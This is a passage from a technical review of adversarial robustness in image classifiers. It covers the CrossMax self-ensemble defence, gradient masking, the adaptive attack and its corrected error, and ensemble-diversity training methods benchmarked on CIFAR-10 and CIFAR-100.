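| CIFAR-10, light adversarial training | 78.1 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.2 | 40.6 | 37.3 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-100, light adversarial training | 51.3 | 44.6 | 43.0 | 42.7 |

The gap is wider for a single self-ensemble, which falls from 53% to 44% on CIFAR-10 and from 46% to 30% on CIFAR-100.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the network's accuracy when it classifies the attacked images a second time. The headline column probably reports this accuracy, measured with fresh noise. In the other columns, an image would then count as misclassified once any perturbation fooled the network during the attack's search.

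The two ways of counting can differ greatly for a random classifier. If it classifies an attacked image correctly on 90% of passes, it has only a 12% chance of doing so 20 times in a row. Counting every failure during a long search may therefore understate robustness, while testing with a single fresh pass overstates it if the attacker can submit the image repeatedly.

Whether the defence set a record depends on which column is used. AutoAttack normally counts an image as misclassified if any of its attacks succeeds, which corresponds to the column with the lowest values. By that measure, the CIFAR-100 version without adversarial training is 5 percentage points below the best earlier result instead of 5 above it. With light adversarial training, the defence is 1 point below the best earlier result on CIFAR-10 and level with it on CIFAR-100.

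### The argument from readable attacks

High accuracy under AutoAttack can also mean that the attack failed to find perturbations that exist. Fort and Lakshminarayanan offered two pieces of evidence against this explanation.

Attacks on the backbone altered CIFAR-100 images by up to 128/255 over 400 gradient steps to make it give the images a chosen label. The changes made sense to a person. The attack turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and turned a cloud into a mountain by using its white areas as snow. Starting from a plain grey square, the same procedure drew recognizable objects. An ordinary ResNet152 and an adversarially trained network also classified an apple drawn this way as an apple, but when images were drawn by attacking either of those two networks, only the network attacked gave them the chosen label.

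Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", the hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. If the model's gradients were useless, following them should produce meaningless noise.

The images show that the gradients carry information about the classes. But an attack that reaches 128/255 has 16 times the usual budget of 8/255, and an attack that can produce a recognizable apple with these gradients at the larger budget may still fail to find a perturbation that works at the smaller one. The multi-resolution input also favours coarse patterns, which are easier for people to recognize whether or not the network is robust.

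Other experiments by Fort and Lakshminarayanan weaken the link further. They attacked ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP models, which have no such defence, building each perturbation as a sum of patterns at different resolutions and adding noise and shifts during the search. These attacks also produced readable pictures, so the search method can make perturbations readable even when the model is fragile.

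### The argument from a plain average

The other evidence was the test of CrossMax's steps on an adversarially trained self-ensemble. Accuracy under attack was 57.8% with the full rule and still 40.6% with a plain mean. Fort and Lakshminarayanan argue that if CrossMax had only been hiding the gradient, replacing it with a mean should have caused a critical loss of robustness.

This is a sensible check because a mean passes gradients through every head, but it removes only one possible cause of gradient masking. Both versions classified randomly altered copies of the image, with the same kind of noise, and both had the same adversarial training, which could have provided some real robustness.

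The higher figure also looks too good. In the main results, a self-ensemble of the same kind classified 58.9% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly. If the one in this test was similar, the attack hardly lowered its accuracy. A small sample could account for a few percentage points, but when an attack at 8/255 has almost no effect, it is more often because the search for adversarial perturbations failed than because the network is robust.

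### How CrossMax and noise mask the gradient

Gradient masking has two sources in this defence.

CrossMax is one of them. Let A_ij be the score that head i gives to class j after the rule's first step, in which each head's favourite class gets 0. The final score of class j is then

s_j = A_(k)j − A_(1)j

where A_(1)j is the highest and A_(k)j the k-th highest of these scores across the heads.

For the right class, both terms are exactly 0 as long as at least k heads rank it first. They stay at 0 under any change too small to alter those heads' predictions, so the gradient of s_j is zero and gives an attacker no information about how to make the heads stop ranking the right class first.

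The gradient for a wrong class can be misleading. An attack that follows it to increase s_j raises the class's k-th highest score but also lowers its score in the head that scores it highest, unless that score is already 0.

Randomness is the other source. Let F(x, ω) be the defence's output for an image x and a random draw ω of noise, shifts and colour changes. The attacker wants a perturbation that works on average over future draws, so the useful gradient is that of the expected loss. A single pass gives the gradient for one draw only. Averaging over N draws gives a better estimate:

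ĝ = (1/N) Σ ∇ₓ L( F(x + δ, ω_i), y ), summed over i = 1 to N

The random error in ĝ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For example, if the error in each entry of a single-draw gradient follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is 5 times the entry's true size, the entry's sign is right only 58% of the time. Correct and incorrect signs mostly cancel, so a step along these signs has 16% of the effect of a step along the true ones. Averaging 25 draws raises the effect to 68%, and averaging 100 draws raises it to 95%. Each draw needs its own pass through the network, so averaging more draws takes the attacker more computing time.

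### The adaptive attack

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr published their attack in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* on November 22, 2024. Fort later found a serious error in their code, and the corrected version, with additional co-authors, appeared in February 2025. Zhang and colleagues trained their own copies of the defence from the public code, without adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues first looked for signs of gradient masking. One check was to examine the loss surface, which shows how the loss changes as an image is altered in different directions. Gradient-based attacks work well when this surface is smooth, but when it is jagged, the local gradient is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. They concluded that the defence's randomness and its rule for combining heads both caused severe masking.

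They also unit-tested the attack on problems where a successful perturbation is known to exist, so any failure must come from the attack itself. A reliable attack should pass almost every time, but this one passed only about 60% of the time.

Even 60% overstates the share of vulnerable images that the standard attack found against the real defence. Suppose that Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 copy classified 87% of clean images correctly, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan's self-ensemble did. The standard attack left its accuracy at 62%, so it fooled the copy on 25% of images. If those were 60% of the vulnerable images, the true robust accuracy would have been about 45%. The adaptive attack later lowered the copy's accuracy to 11%, so the standard attack had found only about a third of the vulnerable images. Perturbations were evidently harder to find against the real defence than in the test.

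The adaptive attack dealt with each source of masking separately. Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of the defence that averages the heads instead of using CrossMax, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. They averaged gradients over many draws to get around the randomness. Both techniques are established, and Tramèr and colleagues had used similar ones against earlier defences.

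Meanwhile, Schlarmann and AutoAttack's developers, Croce and Hein, had been evaluating the defence independently. All three became co-authors on the corrected version, which adds their results with AutoAttack's self-adjusting form of PGD.

The table gives the percentage of 100 images that the defence classified correctly at each stage of the re-evaluation.

| Stage | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
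| Before the adaptive attack | 62 | 48 |
| First version, with oversized perturbations | 4 | 1 |
| Corrected version, within 8/255 | 11 | 14 |

With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 19% for the CIFAR-10 result and about 9% to 22% for CIFAR-100. Both are far below the starting figures and the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept on CIFAR-10 in 2017, although they tested it with a simpler attack.

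This attack's success also bears on whether one perturbation can fool many layers. A perturbation can fool an average of the heads by making one head extremely wrong, but CrossMax is designed to ignore such a head. The perturbations found on the averaged version also fooled CrossMax, so they must have affected many heads. With the released code's setting of k = 3, a wrong class can outscore the right one only if at most two heads still rank the right class first. So, apart from ties, each successful perturbation left nearly every head wrong. Some early heads may have been wrong before the attack, so the attack may not have had to flip them all.

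### The error in the first version

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains what had gone wrong. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly kept the altered image within 8/255 of the image that it had started from. But each new round started from the previous round's altered image, x_(n−1), instead of the original x_0. The limits therefore added up:

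‖x_n − x_0‖∞ ≤ 8n/255

When Fort ran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could produce changes of 160/255, or 63% of the brightness range. Fort's note includes an image altered by about 83/255, with clearly visible noise.

Fort discovered the problem shortly before the NeurIPS conference, after failing to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of the perturbation. Fort traced the error to the attackers' code, which was in a private repository. Zhang confirmed the error by email on December 10, 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later.

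The error mattered most on CIFAR-100, where the corrected accuracy is 14% instead of 1%. The original figures wrongly suggested that the defence had almost no robustness left. But the corrected attack still removes about four fifths of the defence's apparent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about seven tenths on CIFAR-100, so the main finding of the first version still holds.

### Fort's reply

Fort's note is dated January 22, 2025, so it responds to the first version, not the corrected figures. It makes two arguments for the defence.

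First, Fort says that Zhang and colleagues attacked a weaker demonstration version of the model from a public notebook. Fort instead attacked a self-ensemble of all 54 layer heads of the ResNet152, with perturbations of at most 8/255, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

This suggests that the stronger version is somewhat more robust, but the difference from 14% may be small. A figure just above 20% falls within the confidence interval of the corrected result, and Fort gives neither the number of images nor the details of the attack. More importantly, Fort and Lakshminarayanan originally reported 46% for one CIFAR-100 self-ensemble. If the new figure is close to 20%, Fort's own attack cut that by more than half. Fort accepts that the defence is partly vulnerable to adaptive attacks but calls its remaining robustness non-trivial.

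Second, Fort questions whether all successful attacks should count as failures of the defence, since some perturbations may really have changed what the image shows. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, Fort showed the audience two images that had fooled the defence at 8/255 and asked them to choose each image's class from a short list. Most people made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Papernot and McDaniel had made a similar argument about some of the altered digits that fooled deep k-nearest neighbours.

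An attack could in principle change which class people see in a picture, especially one only 32 pixels wide, since many pictures that small are hard to recognize even without an attack. But two selected images can't show how often this happens. A short list of options can also push people towards the attacker's class if it leaves out other plausible answers. A fair test would show people a random sample of attacked images, along with the originals and copies with ordinary noise of the same size, and let them choose from every class.

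The original result would hold only if the attack very often changed an image's real class. If the CIFAR-100 copy classified about 66% of clean images correctly, the corrected attack fooled it on a further 52% of images, which left its accuracy at 14%. To bring that back up to 48%, people would also have to misread about two thirds of the images on which the attack succeeded.

### Jabary's reproduction

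Jabary independently reproduced the defence and tested whether the design gives "zero-cost robustness", meaning state-of-the-art robustness without the extra computation that adversarial training requires. Jabary first rebuilt the model from its published description, then switched to Fort and Lakshminarayanan's code when they released it.

That code contained features the paper had not mentioned, including randomly shuffling the order of the resolutions during training. Jabary compared all eight combinations of three training options: the random noise and other image changes, the shuffling, and light adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method. Shuffling alone made the network less robust. Using all three worked best, so most later tests compared networks trained with all three against networks trained with none.

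Without the three options, PGD aimed at the final layer or an intermediate one could reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost to zero, but with them the same attacks reduced it only slightly. The ensemble of heads nearly always did better than the last layer alone, but it couldn't make up for the missing training, so the design alone did not make the network robust.

Jabary also found that attacks on the whole ensemble were generally ineffective, even though attacks on individual layers could work very well. This could be because the ensemble is robust or because CrossMax gave the attacker poor gradients. Zhang and colleagues' success with an averaged version supports the second explanation.

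Other tests avoided gradients. Jabary covered images with semi-transparent grids of coloured triangles, like those in some CAPTCHAs. These patterns are much more visible than an adversarial perturbation, but a person could still identify every image at up to about half opacity. At that opacity, the self-ensemble with the full training was still more than 50% accurate. An ordinary network trained on the same patterns did better, at nearly 80%, but only on the patterns it had seen.

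Since a fixed pattern doesn't depend on gradients, gradient masking can't explain the self-ensemble's advantage here. The defence may be useful against accidental or unoptimized distortions even though it fails against a determined attacker. However, the full training included both adversarial examples and noise, so these results don't show which produced the benefit.

### Separating the layers from the noise and CrossMax

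The tests of this defence don't show how much of its robustness comes from the intermediate layers. Separating the components would require testing six classifiers, which combine either ordinary or multi-resolution input with predictions from the last layer alone, an average of all the heads, or CrossMax. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested all six in some form, but the datasets, budgets and training differed between tests.

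| Input | Last layer only | Average of all heads | CrossMax over all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Falls to zero at about 3/255 | Falls to zero at about 3/255 | Above zero at 5/255 |
| Multi-resolution | 41% at 8/255 | 41% at 8/255, on CIFAR-100 with light adversarial training | 53% at 8/255 |

Except where noted, these results are for CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. All six come from standard attacks. Only the classifier in the bottom right corner was also tested with the adaptive attack, which reduced the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' copy to 11%. They did not test the versions with light adversarial training, so the headline figures of 78% and 51% have been neither confirmed nor refuted.

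Standard attacks make any component that masks gradients look more effective than it is, by an unknown amount. The 12-point rise from the backbone to the self-ensemble on CIFAR-10 could come from real disagreement between layers, or from CrossMax hindering the attack's search. The backbone's 41% could be partly due to the noise.

Running the same adaptive attack on all six classifiers would help show which components provide the robustness. If the multi-resolution backbone also kept about 11% accuracy, the layer heads would have added nothing that survives a good attack. If it fell to zero while the average of the heads kept 11%, the heads would account for the remaining robustness and CrossMax would have contributed only masking. Testing a version with multi-resolution copies but no random changes would separate the effect of blurring from that of noise.

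## Training layers to resist attack or to fail differently

Fort and Lakshminarayanan found layer decorrelation in a ResNet152 that had not been trained for it. Training can aim for a similar effect either by making every head harder to fool or by giving the predictors different weaknesses so that a perturbation that fools one does not fool the others.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

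Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the worst perturbation of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training images. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With ten PGD steps, each training step takes about 11 forward-backward passes through the network instead of one.

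Adversarial training depends on the quality of the attack used during training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack couldn't reliably find perturbations that worked. A defence that masks gradients can therefore weaken the adversarial training it is combined with.

### Training several exits at once

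The formula above protects only one output. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, extended it to multi-exit networks:

min over θ of E[ Σ w_i ( L_i(x, y) + L_i(x + δ*, y) ) ]

where L_i is the loss at exit i and w_i is a fixed weight. They compared three ways to choose the training perturbation δ*:

- **Last exit:** δ* maximizes the loss at the final exit only.
- **Average:** δ* maximizes the average loss over all exits, which makes it a joint attack with equal weights.
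- **Max-average:** The trainer attacks each exit separately, then keeps the perturbation that causes the highest average loss.

The main test used a ResNet-38 with six early exits and a final one, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. The table gives the network's percentage accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Last exit | Average | Max-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
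| None | 92.4 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| On exit 2 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 |
| On the last exit | 0.1 | 42.7 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| On the average loss | 0.0 | 9.1 | 42.1 | 43.3 |
| Max-average | 0.0 | 7.2 | 40.5 | 43.4 |

A network trained against attacks on its last exit had 42.7% accuracy under that attack but only 5.6% under an attack on exit 2. All the exits had trained on the altered images, but those images were made to fool the last exit, not exit 2. Robustness at the output therefore doesn't automatically extend to earlier exits. The gap was smaller in a MobileNetV2 with three exits, which after the same training had 46.7% accuracy under an attack on the last exit and 35.2% under an attack on the average loss.

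Max-average training closed most of this gap. The network's lowest accuracy under any of these attacks was 43.3%, compared with 42.3% for an adversarially trained ResNet-38 with a single output, so the six extra exits added only about one percentage point of robustness. The network also needed 27% less computation to classify an image, because it classified many images at an early exit. It used one exit's answer for each image instead of combining them, so this result doesn't test a self-ensemble.

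The 43.3% figure is probably too high. Hu and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy under any single attack, instead of counting only the images that withstood all of them. They also used a fairly short PGD search, and none of their attacks was designed specifically to make an early exit both wrong and confident.

### Weak layers inside a robust network

The year before, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, had looked for weak layers in a different way. They didn't attach heads. Instead, they changed a layer's activations directly and let the rest of the network finish the computation. If T_i is the part of the network after layer i, the attacker looks for a change η that makes

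T_i( f_i(x) + η )

give the wrong class. To set a sensible limit on η, they measured how much ordinary adversarial images changed the activations at that layer.

In adversarially trained networks, accuracy was generally lower under attacks on the intermediate activations than under attacks on the image. But an attacker who controls only the image can't produce every change in the activations. Kumari and colleagues tested how much this matters by searching for images that reproduced the harmful activations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 47.5% under this attack and 47.4% under 10-step PGD, so the weakness inside the network gave the attacker almost no advantage. On MNIST, the attack was slightly stronger than PGD, reducing accuracy to 90.8% compared with 92.5%.

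The weakness was still useful for training. Latent adversarial training takes an adversarially trained network and minimizes a mixture of two losses:

ω · L( f(x + δ), y ) + (1 − ω) · L( T_m( f_m(x) + η ), y )

The first term covers attacks on the image and the second covers attacks on the activations of one chosen layer m. Two more passes through the CIFAR-10 training data raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 46.2% to 53.0%, and accuracy on clean images from 87.3% to 87.8%. Replacing η with random noise gave 46.4% under the same attack, so the direction of the change mattered. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 22.2% to 26.4%.

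Kumari and colleagues reported results for the layer that worked best on each dataset, which may overstate the gain. But much of the gain remained under AutoAttack, a stronger test. RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 model at 49.1% accuracy under that attack, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model, which has the same architecture. This is some of the better evidence that training intermediate layers to resist attack can make a network more robust, although the improvement is in the network's ordinary output and doesn't involve a vote among layers.

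Later methods also trained or modified hidden layers. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) perturbs several layers during training, following the sign of the loss gradient at each one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a plug-in for adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the plug-in raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack by 5.0 percentage points and slightly lowered its accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under attack counted an image as correct only if none of four standard attacks fooled the network.

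### Penalizing aligned gradients

The second approach accepts that each predictor is fragile and tries to keep their weaknesses apart. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, did this for groups of separate networks. For networks a and b, let g_a and g_b be the gradients of their losses with respect to the image. The similarity of the two networks' weaknesses is

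cos(a, b) = g_a·g_b / ( ‖g_a‖₂ ‖g_b‖₂ )

The most similar pair in the group offers the attacker the easiest route, so one would like to minimize the largest cosine. But a maximum depends on only one pair at a time, which makes training slow. Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced it with a smooth approximation, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(a, b) ), summed over all pairs

They added this to the networks' average loss on clean images:

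(1/N) Σ L_i + λ · GAL

where λ sets how much diversity counts relative to accuracy. If three networks have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, half of GAL's pressure falls on the first pair and a quarter on each of the others.

GAL also needs a different activation function in the networks. The usual one, ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input, which makes many gradient entries zero and limits the penalty's effect. Kariyappa and Qureshi used a variant with a small slope for negative inputs.

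They trained five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations computed on five other networks. At a budget of 0.03 of the brightness range, just under 8/255, the defense raised accuracy under the most damaging attack from 8.6% to 50.0%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%. This tested only transfer, because the attacker never used the defended networks' own gradients.

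### A diversity defence that fell to a longer search

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the networks' wrong answers instead of their gradients. Their method removes the right class from each network's vector of probabilities, scales the remaining vector to length 1, and trains the networks to make these vectors point in different directions. If one network's runner-up for a dog image is "cat" and another's is "horse", an attacker should find it harder to push both to the same wrong class.

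They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the ensemble had apparently beaten a leading adversarially trained model at twice that budget, which was unlikely. The original PGD test had also used only ten steps. They then improved the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
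| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Another attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Most of this drop came from running an ordinary attack properly. Tramèr and colleagues found no sign that the training objective masked gradients, and they didn't need a special method to handle several networks.

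They also broke two other ensembles. One gave each network a different yes-or-no task, such as separating a random half of the classes from the rest, and matched the combined answers to a code for each class. Its accuracy fell from 57% to below 5% at about 8/255. The other took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. Attacking the average of the networks' probabilities instead of the vote cut its accuracy to 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues later used a similar shortcut against CrossMax.

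### Low transfer without much robustness

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, cited this failure and proposed a more direct way to separate weaknesses. Their method uses intermediate layers, much as Sabour and colleagues' attack did. It takes an image x and an unrelated source image x_s with label y_s, and looks for a slightly altered source image that network i represents as x at layer l:

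x′ = the z that minimizes ‖f_i^l(z) − f_i^l(x)‖₂², subject to ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f_i^l is network i up to layer l. If x_s shows a ship and x a dog, x′ still looks like a ship, but its layer-l activations in network i are close to those of the dog image. The other networks then train to label x′ as a ship. Each network takes a turn as network i, so each learns to resist images that exploit the others' weaknesses. The method picks a new layer l at random for each pass through the data.

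This almost eliminated transfer between networks. In a group of three, 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one network also fooled another at a budget of 0.03. The rate was 60% to 70% with Pang and colleagues' method, and with GAL it was more than 80% between two of the three networks.

Yet Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that robustness against a direct attack on the whole group remained quite low. This fits the K-head calculation, in which fooling three networks with unrelated gradients takes only 1.7 times the perturbation budget for fooling one. Attacks transferred less between DVERGE's networks than between the exits of one network in *NEO-KD*, so DVERGE is a stronger test of disagreement as a defense. Its low robustness suggests that disagreement gives little protection against an attacker who targets everything at once.

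*TRS* (2021) gives another reason why low similarity between gradients isn't enough. The gradients can change as the attack moves the image. Suppose the gradient of network b's loss changes by at most β times the distance moved. For a perturbation δ,

L_b(x + δ) ≤ L_b(x) + g_b·δ + (β/2)·‖δ‖₂²

If an attack on network a moves at right angles to g_b, the middle term is zero. But the last term still allows network b's loss to rise by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. A small β, which means a smooth loss, limits that rise.

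*TRS* therefore penalizes both problems for every pair of networks:

λ_a · |cos(a, b)| + λ_b · max over nearby x̂ of ( ‖∇L_a(x̂)‖₂ + ‖∇L_b(x̂)‖₂ )

The first term uses the absolute value of the cosine, because exactly opposite gradients would mean that the networks contradict each other. GAL instead rewards opposite gradients. The second term searches around each image for the point where the gradients are largest and shrinks them there. This search makes the method closely related to adversarial training.

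The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, under a direct 50-step PGD attack on each ensemble, as reported in *TRS*.

| Training | ε = 0.01 (2.6/255) | ε = 0.02 (5.1/255) |
|---|---|---|
| GAL | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| DVERGE | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| Cosine penalty alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine penalty and short gradients at the clean image | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| Full TRS | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The cosine penalty did not help by itself, and accuracy rose only as the smoothness requirement became stricter. The comparison did not include an ensemble trained for smoothness alone, so the cosine penalty may have contributed little even to the full method. With perturbations of 5.1/255, the best of these ensembles misclassified 85% of images.

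### When the predictors share layers

GAL, DVERGE and TRS all assume separate networks, which can change their weights independently. Two heads on one network can't.

For example, suppose that two heads take the same layer as input, and that layer's activations vary in two directions. Changes to the image move the activations ten times as far along the first direction as along the second. If one head weights the two directions by (1, 1) and the other by (1, −1), their gradients with respect to the activations are perpendicular. But their gradients with respect to the image are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. To make the image gradients perpendicular, the second head would need weights of (1, −100). It would then rely almost entirely on the weaker direction, which may carry little information about the class.

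If the network underneath is frozen, as in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's self-ensemble, a cosine penalty can only change the heads, and may make them much less accurate. Training the shared layers too gives more ways to reduce the penalty, but each adjustment affects every head above it. Heads at different depths have more freedom than two heads on one layer, because the layers between them can alter how the same change affects each head.

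DVERGE is harder to apply within a single network. It trains one predictor to classify an image as a ship even when the image has been altered so that another predictor's activations match those for a dog. If both predictors are heads placed after the layer where the activations match, and the match is exact, each head receives the same input for the altered ship as for the real dog and can't tell them apart. Training could then succeed only by changing the shared layers so that no small perturbation produces the match. That would make the shared layers robust, so in a single network, training layers to fail differently would partly amount to training them to resist attack.

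Sharing layers also saves computation, because one pass through the network gives every head's prediction, while three separate networks need three passes. Self-distillation increased transfer between the exits in *NEO-KD*, so training the heads to differ might reduce it. But the DVERGE results suggest that even a large reduction would do little against a joint attack unless each head also became more robust.

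*LOTOS* (2024) works at the layer level but still trains an ensemble of separate models. It notes that diversity methods increasingly add adversarial training.

### Ensembles trained on attacks

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, take this combination further. In collaborative ensemble adversarial training, the trainer attacks the average prediction of three networks, then trains each network on the result. When network a is learning, the method checks how much the other two disagree about the right class. It then adds

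exp( μ · |p_b − p_c| ) · | f_a(x̃) − f_a(x) |²

to network a's loss. Here p_b and p_c are the probabilities that the other networks give to the right class, x̃ is the attacked image, and f_a is network a's prediction. With μ = 5, an image to which the others give 0.9 and 0.2 gets 33 times the weight of one on which they agree. Network a has the deciding vote on such images, so the method works hardest to keep its answer stable there. A similar term protects accuracy on clean images.

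Li and colleagues retrained the older methods with adversarial training and tested them with AutoAttack on groups of three ResNet-20 networks, using a perturbation size of about 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 84.2 | 36.1 | 60.0 | 15.8 |
| GAL | 79.6 | 34.7 | 57.5 | 16.0 |
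| TRS | 80.4 | 39.1 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| DVERGE | 85.4 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 18.9 |
| Collaborative training | 85.7 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 27.7 |

The new weighting explains only part of this lead. With plain adversarial training against the whole group and none of the added terms, the three networks already had 56.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. The full method had 59.3%, and the best of the older diversity methods that Li and colleagues tested had 51.4%. The diversity penalties may not account for the whole gap between the older methods and plain adversarial training, because the training settings also differed. For instance, the first three methods in the table used one optimizer for all three networks, which Li and colleagues say creates conflicts.

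A fourth network raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about one percentage point. For comparison, a single ResNet-18 on RobustBench has 52.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with almost the same clean accuracy, though it is much larger than a ResNet-20.

### Current records and their cost

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 73.7% of images correctly under attack at 8/255 and 93.7% of clean images. The best CIFAR-100 model classified 42.7% correctly under attack and 75.2% of clean images. Both are single, very large networks with adversarial training, from 2024 and 2023 respectively. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the same figures for comparison.

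MeanSparse, second on both lists, shows how easily a change to a network's layers can look like progress. It adds an operator that sparsifies the features inside an adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, it seems to raise the CIFAR-10 record to 75.3%. An attack that replaces the operator's unhelpful gradient with an approximation lowers this to 73.1%, slightly below the same network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, the figure falls from 44.8% to 42.3%, again just below the original network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) nevertheless calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on its AutoAttack score.

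Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared RobustBench's models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. About half of all the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the same one. Among identical designs, the gaps were 7.9 and 14.0 points. The CIFAR-10 record holder does better than most but is still 5.8 points behind the best ordinary classifier.

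Without adversarial training, GAL lost 4.9 points on clean images, which is small compared with these figures, but it gave almost no protection against a direct attack.

The record-setting models also take a lot of computation to train. The CIFAR-10 model used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the original training set, and the CIFAR-100 model used 50 million. Diversity training with DVERGE takes about as much computation as adversarial training, because it also searches for altered images at every step. Max-average training in *Triple Wins* needs a separate attack for each of the seven exits, though attacks on early exits run through only part of the network.

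One-step attacks take less compute than multi-step attacks, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan used them for their light adversarial training. On a small CIFAR-100 network, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 22.7% accuracy under AutoAttack for a one-step method with added noise, compared with 23.8% for ten-step PGD training. At a larger perturbation budget of 32/255, the one-step method's accuracy fell to zero, while PGD training kept 4.1%.
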